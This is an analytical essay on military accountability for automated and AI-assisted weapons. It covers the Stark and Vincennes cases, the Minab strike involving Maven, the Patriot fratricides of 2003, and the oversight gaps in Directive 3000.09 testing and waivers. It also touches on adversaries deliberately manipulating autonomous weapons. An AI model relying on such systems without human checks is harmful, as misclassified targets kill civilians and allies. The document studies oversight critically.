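Two disasters in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart, showed American captains what their superiors would punish. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and its aircraft regularly flew down the Gulf to attack tankers. The Stark's crew tracked the jet on radar and radioed the pilot to identify himself, but did not expect an attack.

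The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a human order. The crew had left it on standby, which made some sense because the Gulf was full of friendly and civilian traffic that a gun on automatic might fire at by mistake. Captain Glenn Brindel was not in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat, when the missiles came in.

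The rules of engagement had allowed Brindel to defend his ship, and the Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp faulted him for not being ready to do so. The Navy relieved him within weeks. Sharp recommended courts-martial for Brindel and for the officer in charge of the ship's weapons at the time. Admiral Frank Kelso, who made the decision, reprimanded both men instead. Brindel retired early and his subordinate resigned, so the case against them never went to court.

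On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was in Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant vessels. Its radar operators mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers III authorised two missiles about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which could automate most of the work from tracking a target to firing. The official investigation by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* traces part of the confusion to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate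 the change in their heads or on paper during combat. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully during development for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty's 153-page report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built Aegis.

Rogers nevertheless kept his command. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against him, and the Pentagon accepted that he had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who had coordinated the ship's air defence. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a high decoration, for his service as captain of the Vincennes.

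Brindel lost his career after never firing, while Rogers got a medal despite firing at the wrong aircraft. After the attack on the Stark, the US military had also made clearer to captains in the Gulf that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Rogers almost certainly knew what had happened to Brindel. But the comparison is flawed because the dead on the Stark were American sailors and the dead on Flight 655 were mostly Iranian civilians. The Navy may have been responding to who died more than to the kind of mistake. Still, the American military does sometimes punish officers for killing foreign civilians, as it did after Kunduz.

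The two cases still show why career accountability can push a captain towards automation. Suppose that over 1,000 patrols, crews who must approve every shot let three missiles through and wrongly shoot down one aircraft, while guns on automatic let one missile through and wrongly shoot down two aircraft. If either kind of disaster ends a captain's career, human approval ends four careers and automation ends three. If the navy punishes only the missile hits, as it did in 1987 and 1988, human approval ends three careers and automation ends one. With these invented figures, human approval is better for a captain's career only if a wrongful shot harms it more than twice as much as a missile hit. The air-defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 killed allies and fellow Americans, so the aftermath of those cases is a useful check on whether a navy or army ever punishes wrongful shots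 that heavily.

Filler makes the same point in moral terms. If a commander sticks to a slower human process when a well-constrained AI system would have protected his troops or spared civilians, he has accepted avoidable harm to keep his own conscience clear. An investigating officer could easily use that reasoning in a finding against the commander.

Militaries do not always hold officers responsible for a failed defence, however. On 1 March 2026 an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's investigation concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent loss of life, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. A surviving officer had complained to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against such drones and that senior officers had ignored warnings. Relatives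 of the dead told CBS News they saw a lack of accountability.

### The strike on Minab

The attack on the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the clearest recent test of whether an officer is held responsible for an AI-assisted strike. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the most detailed account of the military's inquiry, and relies on unnamed officials who took part in it.

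The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and a wall separated it from the compound by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Maven software therefore received the site with its old military label and recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven did in minutes much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

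In the spring, officials had called an AI error unlikely and traced the mistake to outdated target coding, Just Security reported. The later account is compatible with that. People had not updated the label, and it stayed wrong partly because others assumed the software would detect the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to asking whether an AI misidentified the school, because the question treats the software as a separate source of error rather than as part of a larger targeting system. An analysis in Lawfare likewise attributes the problem to the Defense Department, not its AI.

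Almost everyone in this sequence has a defence. The analyst recorded the change, the planners used the approved software, and the commanders worked to a deadline set by the administration. An ordinary bureaucracy can spread blame across this many people without AI, but here the staff could also rely on Maven, which cannot be relieved of command as an officer can.

The investigation began conventionally, with Central Command appointing a general from outside its own ranks, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. It planned to interview everyone from the planners and commanders to those who fired, according to Michigan Public (2026). Officials said months ago that the work was nearly complete. Hegseth's advisers still planned to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon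 plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and by early December 2026 it had not appeared. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime and wrote that the failure "went beyond negligence". That distinction would matter in a criminal court, but neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

As of early December 2026, no American officer is publicly known to have been disciplined over Minab or any other AI-assisted strike. The Pentagon may have done so quietly, and Congress is still considering provisions that would force it to hand over the report, so the absence of a known case is weak evidence of a settled policy. To discipline an officer over such a strike, superiors would also need to know that AI played a part. A military spokesperson said the US military has "no way of knowing" whether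 it used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Filler argues that AI can strengthen accountability because it can record what information a commander saw and which options he rejected, but this works only if the military keeps those records and lets investigators use them.

So far, career accountability has given commanders little visible reason to slow down when choosing targets across a campaign. An officer who watched Minab from another headquarters has seen the administration demand a thousand targets in a day and has not seen anyone lose a post for trusting the list. That might change if the Pentagon relieved a senior commander for failing to check what the software recommended. The only publicly known change to Maven gives staff who relied on the software to catch stale data more reason to do so. A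 person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed.

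## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what followed

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, two British and one American. In the sceptical reply, fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake, is one of the reasons for militaries to distrust automated weapons, and these are its best-known cases. They also show what happens to the people responsible when a wrongful shot kills people on their own side, which did not happen in the Vincennes case.

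### How a battery classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. A missing reply makes the computer more likely to classify the object as hostile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either. The computer then shows the crew a symbol for its classification.

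*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a psychologist's account of his 35 years of work on the Patriot system, describes two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is at best on the loop. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, but they have few other ways to influence an engagement.

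The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, where the radar picture was more crowded and ambiguous. Hawley's early studies found automatic mode too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

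Ballistic missiles changed that, because they arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was confident in the system afterward, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper of trouble if the Army kept using automatic mode this way, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

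Patriot's mission in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Crews could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In both fatal shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just started its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew. McCarthy (2013) explains in a thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the pilot was making a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is near the runway and then dives.

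The computer classified the diving Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

IFF should have corrected the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and got no answer. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit might not display. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to battalion headquarters and could reach headquarters only by radio through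 a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was cut off, not because the computer was in charge.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

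In McCarthy's view, the radio relay was too slow for the crew to check with headquarters in that minute. But headquarters could have used the relay earlier to tell the crew to narrow the computer's criteria by hand.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the military disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

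### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day (25 March in some accounts), a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no Americans, according to Central Command (Fox News, *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*). Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the Pentagon would examine the automatic mode as a possible cause, because in that mode the radar could lock on without an operator.

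The pilot made an identification error too. He believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system and decided himself, not through automation, to fire before it could fire at him. Allied aircrew had already learned to fear the Patriot batteries. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history of the air war in which pilots took violent evasive action and made frantic calls to radar aircraft to get Patriots to break their locks.

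UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April he was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. By then, commanders had added a safeguard because of the Tornado shootdown. Batteries could leave the computer in automatic mode, but they kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target.

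That night a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". IFF offered little protection, since operators would not expect a ballistic missile to answer an IFF signal. The rules of engagement offered little protection either, since Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles.

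Seconds after the first report, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The second report should have raised their confidence much less than it did, because it was not independent confirmation if interference between radars created the track.

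Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the Post's report of Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge there, told the batteries only to bring their launchers to ready, meaning to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported that Navy officials told White's father it was probably over within four seconds of White's warning to his flight leader. It also reported that a Patriot operator has "just seconds" to override the machine.

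Commanders had added a new safeguard that required a human decision before firing. If Hawley is right, it failed because the officer who made that decision did not know, or had forgotten, that with the automation "ready" now meant "fire".

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. A reprimand may have followed privately, but nobody is known to have lost a command for killing the three allied airmen. The captain of the Stark had lost his career for failing to fire, so the Patriot cases are no evidence that the military punishes wrongful shots more heavily than failures to stop an incoming missile, even when the dead are American and British.

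### How rare errors add up

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and about 60 Patriot units (up to 40 American and 22 from four other countries). If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million, chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. At an error rate of one in a million, the expected number of mistakes is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 91 per cent.

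The figure of 2.46 million overstates how many times aircraft passed batteries, because no battery could see the whole of Iraq. If the true figure was a tenth of that, the chance of at least one mistake falls to 22 per cent. But a computer that classifies an aircraft repeatedly during its flight has many chances to misclassify it. The board wrote only that there were millions of observations, which is enough for its argument.

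The actual error rate was probably worse than one in a million, since the two shootdowns were only the errors that no person or computer caught in time. CBS News cites an Army report that batteries in various parts of the theatre displayed missiles that did not exist. The computers usually corrected themselves. In one command post, a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

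For an operator, the useful figure is the share of alarms that are false. Patriot units engaged nine real ballistic missiles. If each caused one alarm, and the computers also produced the 2.5 false alarms calculated above, about one alarm in five would be false. If the error rate were one in 100,000 instead, there would be about 25 false alarms, making up nearly three-quarters of the total. The system would still be classifying 99.999 per cent of its observations of friendly aircraft correctly, so crews who had heard only about its accuracy would have had little idea how often to doubt an alarm.

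The result depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. With 900 real missiles and the same 25 false alarms, fewer than 3 per cent of alarms would be false, and hesitation might lead to far more deaths than it prevented. The Defense Science Board similarly called the largely automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war. The design also did its main job, as the batteries almost certainly destroyed all nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths.

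Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. The commonly quoted figure, that three of twelve engagements, or a quarter, involved friendly aircraft, also counts the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it.

### Training or software

Hawley puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. Watching an automated system for long periods is hard because people lose concentration when nothing happens and then have to work out the situation in seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If all 62 units had kept watch for the full 30 days, they would have averaged one real engagement per 5,000 hours or so on duty, so most crews would never have seen a real missile to compare with the false ones.

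The Army had made this worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' training and experience levels. An Army board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever it is called in the manual. He adds that having "a warm body" at the console can satisfy a rule that requires human control.

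In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks further back, to how the Army bought the software. He argues that Raytheon worked through a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing, and that soldiers had a say only near the end, when it was too late and too expensive to change the basic design. For example, Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel from his own user tests that was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway.

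The two explanations overlap. Ding uses Hawley as a major source, and reports that Hawley saw the purchasing process as the biggest obstacle to safer performance in Iraq. The two accounts differ most on how much a better crew could have done with the same machine. Ding doubts that experienced operators would have substantially reduced the risk, because they would still have had little time or information to help them overrule the computer. The British finding on the Tornado counts against this view, since a crew that waited would probably have seen the symbol change. Waiting would have been a dangerous habit against real anti-radiation missiles, but training on Iraq's actual weapons and on false alarms could have taught the crew when to wait.

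Ding has a better case with the F/A-18. A display that warned the tactical director that his order would launch a missile might have saved White, and operators could have asked for such a warning during development. Ding concedes that the ghost tracks would have been hard to foresee.

Neither explanation fully accounts for how much the Army already knew. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests earlier that decade, according to CBS News. Exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002 also had friendly-fire problems, and in one, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation. *Machine Failing* itself notes that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither fixed the fault nor covered it in operator training.

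The slow and rigid purchasing process explains why the fault was expensive to fix, but not why it was left out of the training, where adding it would have been cheap. Coyle's explanation fits better. He told CBS News that the people running the programme put hitting the target first and gave friendly fire less money and attention. He dates the warnings about communication between air-defence systems to the early 1990s in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This weakens the sceptical reply, because test results indicating that the system would kill friendly aircrew did little to restrain the Army until the deaths occurred.

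### What the military changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted most strongly. After White's death it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force officer controlling the airspace. There was often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. In Hawley's words, the restriction "took Patriot out of the fight". He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

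This was institutional restraint in the middle of a war. It came from a service whose pilots had to fly over the batteries, and it restricted another service's weapons. The Army's first response, after the Tornado shootdown, had been to keep automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. Rivalry between services can evidently restrain automation when one service operates the weapon and another bears the risk.

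But the restriction did the Air Force little harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley attributes this to luck. If a missile had killed fifty soldiers while a battery waited for permission to fire, the policy would have been much harder for a general to defend. That did not happen in the 2003 war, so it is unknown whether the Air Force would have kept the policy if it had.

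The longer-term reforms kept the automation and added supervision. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control over major actions, which it said would need new software, displays and training. It also asked the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and to share information better between air-defence systems. The Army changed the chain of command to increase oversight of decisions to engage, upgraded the software and adjusted the displays. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications.

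The British also acted on their side of the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure.

Hawley considered the most important American change to be the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. His overall verdict in 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, was still gloomy. The Army had not substantially lengthened training. It still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really good at this one, because that was how it managed everybody's career. Operational tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. (How far tests can prevent such failures is a separate subject.)

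So the Army kept the automation that had killed friendly aircrew. It could hardly have removed it without giving up defence against ballistic missiles, because people are too slow to control each step. Even Hawley, who had predicted the failures, supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks.

The Patriot record is also a weak guide to whether a military would let software choose targets across a campaign. When a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, the victim is identified within hours, and another service or an ally demands an explanation. When a target list contains a mistake, the people killed are usually strangers to the staff who approved it, and the staff may never learn of the error. A military would therefore face little of the pressure that made the Air Force act in 2003.

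### The Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It fired two SM-2 missiles, and the second narrowly missed another F/A-18. During the incident, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Both crew members of the first jet ejected, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The ships had been defending themselves against drones and cruise missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook a returning jet for one of those missiles, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

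The Navy's investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) lists rushed training and failed equipment among the causes. The jets had appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). Computers therefore contributed to the confusion, but in the published findings the investigators blamed people for misreading it and did not describe a weapon that fired by itself. The captain left the ship after a standard two-year tour, and it is unclear from the redacted report whether the Navy removed him for cause.

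The comparison with 2003 matters because a crew that made its own decision still shot at friendly aircraft. Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent fratricide if that person relies on bad information. An advocate of automation could argue that a machine that combined all the data correctly would have held fire. Warships have their own reasons for automating their defences, and their crews often have less time to react than a Patriot crew.

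The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, is harder to interpret. Everyone on board survived. The United States and Kuwait both acknowledged friendly fire but at first gave no details. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that the consensus blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but offered no direct evidence. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report whose anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

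The Journal's version at least came from people who claimed to know. If it is correct, a fighter pilot shot down three allied aircraft, and the case has little to do with automated air defence. If a Patriot fired, one would still need to know whether it was in automatic mode and what its crew saw on their screens. The early reports don't establish either point, so despite the magazine's headline, the incident cannot count as evidence that automation failed.

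## Unreliable systems and the tests they must pass

The US Army deployed the Patriot missile system to Iraq even though exercises had exposed its friendly-fire problems. So the failures of AI systems will not be enough to keep people in command. Someone with the power to stop a weapon has to learn about its failures in time and take them seriously.

### Why brittleness is worse in war

A brittle system works in the conditions its designers built it for and fails without warning outside them. Civilian machines can be brittle too, but an enemy will study a weapon to learn what makes it fail. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from a US defence research agency trained a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it for six days. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded.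 Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

A system's average test score means little against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. A detector that works in 99 out of 100 test scenes has a 1 per cent failure rate only if nobody deliberately chooses the scenes. An enemy who discovers the scene in which the detector fails will recreate it as often as he can.

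Adversaries may also try to make an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident with such a weapon. He argued that this makes adversaries more likely to cause accidents deliberately, by manipulating systems that the Pentagon has fielded in a hurry.

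Testers cannot easily make up for the scarcity of combat data. If a weapon gets through 300 realistic trials without a wrongful attack, its true error rate could still be 1 per cent, because a weapon with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error. Simulators can run that many cheaply, but only with enemy tactics their programmers thought of.

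Human crews also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at the same time. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target in any battle. If their errors are unrelated, about ten drones will go wrong each time, and a commander can plan for that. If they all run the same software and the same conditions confuse it, 99 battles may pass without an error before all 1,000 drones go wrong in the hundredth. Both cases average ten errors per battle, but in the second, a commander who has seen fifty battles without an error has had no warning that all the drones could fail at once.

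### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addresses brittleness by requiring every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to pass realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. Many autonomous weapons also need a senior review, with approval from three top officials before formal development and from three again before fielding.

Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or uncrewed vehicles are exempt from the review, but only if they target equipment and not people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. An approved weapon needs a new review if developers substantially change its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment.

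| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations that the equipment, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
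| Testing | A plan for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Results of those tests, and proof that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Limits and monitoring | A design that keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator | A system for noticing changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |
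| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The directive requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who sign decide what is acceptable, and they may well accept more errors during a war than before it.

The exemptions are also wider than they look. One, which dates from 2023, covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog that carries supplies through enemy territory could come under attack, so its maker could mount an autonomous gun on it without senior approval. If the robot came near enemy tanks, it could fire at them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

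Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the provision a loophole. The Pentagon does not need the consent of the congressional defence committees, but a recent law requires it to notify them of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

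The waiver covers the senior review but not the separate testing requirement. Formally, a weapon with a waiver must still pass its tests, but nobody has to show the results to three senior officials before troops use it.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the programmes that did had received waivers.

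Another possible explanation is that programmes had not yet reached the stage that requires review. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles the requests, stressed in 2023 that the directive does not cover early research, laboratory work or field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, the most advanced autonomous programmes were still in those early phases, including the Air Force's robotic combat aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ships.

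The Pentagon then became less open, and throughout 2023 it refused to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August, a senior official told the outlet that the process had started but that the details were classified. Legislators may know more, because until the end of 2029 the law requires a yearly report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

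No weapon is publicly known to have failed the review. The review may still have an effect, because a programme manager who doesn't want to collect the signatures can keep an operator in the decision, so that the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The review's records wouldn't show such choices. But Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision was meant to give managers "a green light", because they now know exactly which criteria they have to meet. The review may therefore speed up careful programmes as well as discourage careless ones.

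### How testing slows delegation, and how it loses force

Testing takes time before a weapon enters service and again whenever its software changes. The directive requires further checks after each change to make sure the change has not degraded critical safety features. If a drone's developer issues an update every two weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, and each retest takes three weeks, a year of updates requires 78 weeks of testing. The military can run several tests at once, bundle the updates or deploy some untested. A unit losing drones to jamming every day will be tempted to deploy updates untested.

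Preventing this depends partly on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 so that people outside the weapons programmes would judge whether weapons work in combat conditions. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees meet those standards.

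Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate bill would meanwhile give it new duties for autonomous weapons, and Congress can still restore the money. The Army, Navy and Air Force would still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders would have time to check whether those tests were too easy.

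The pressure to approve is also growing. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September memorandum on defences against drones requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, and that denials officials cannot settle quickly must go to higher levels. Approving a request does not require the same paperwork, so an official who is unsure now has a personal incentive to approve. Approvers must also issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Some of these rules are sensible, such as the ban on repeating a safety review for the same system and use when nothing important has changed.

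Testing may also lose its independence. At the end of September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to set up the planned headquarters for autonomous warfare. Under the new arrangements, a task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers will know what combat units need, but a bad test result will delay their own organisation's deployments.

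A report in October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that oversight was already limited. According to KJZZ, the office surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may only show that the teams were looking for them. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, although some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

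The directive may also change more often. The Pentagon previously had to review such directives only every ten years, but NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June, requires it to review this one annually. Annual reviews could help the rules keep pace with the technology, but they also give opponents of the tests more chances to weaken them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic, which provides its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force. His objection to leaving that decision to machines would remain even if the models became reliable enough.

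The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that elected leaders and the chain of command, not a private company, should decide how the military fights. A defence official later told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The Pentagon also says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the two sides disagreed less about current practice than about who may rule out future uses.

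The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Bloomberg's June report, carried by NDTV, still described Anthropic as a supplier to the classified networks.

By then the government had made its position general policy. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.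 However, the memorandum does not expressly forbid contracts that rule out particular uses.

OpenAI says it has contracts of that kind. In a statement of principles on 8 July, a month after the memorandum, it said that its contracts with the Pentagon allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". They also exclude mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon objects less to limits on use than to Anthropic's particular terms or how Anthropic insists on them.

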